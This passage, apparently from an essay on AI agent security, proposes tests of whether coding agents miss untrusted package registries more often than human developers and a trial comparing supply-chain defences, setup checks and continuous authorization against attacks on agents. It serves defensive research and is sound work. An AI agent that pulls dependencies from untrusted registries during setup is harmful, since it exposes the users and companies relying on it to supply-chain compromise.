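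A better test would give developers the same projects that Bagmar and Saraf gave to agents, without mentioning security. If the developers missed untrusted registries about as often as the agents did, the problem would look like an old supply-chain weakness. If they caught many more, delegating setup to agents would add a risk of its own. The test would not show how best to handle permissions and credentials.

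That would require comparing the defences directly. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* acknowledges that it lacks a controlled comparison with well-built alternatives, such as short-lived authorisations. A trial could run the same agents, tasks and attacks under three arrangements: supply-chain tools alone, those tools plus a check on every setup event, and those tools plus continuous verification. It should count blocked attacks, completed tasks and prompts to the user. If the setup check stopped attacks that the other two arrangements missed, without many more prompts, the case for treating setup separately would be much stronger. If it stopped only the attacks that the others also stopped, companies could reasonably leave setup to the teams that already manage their software and access.
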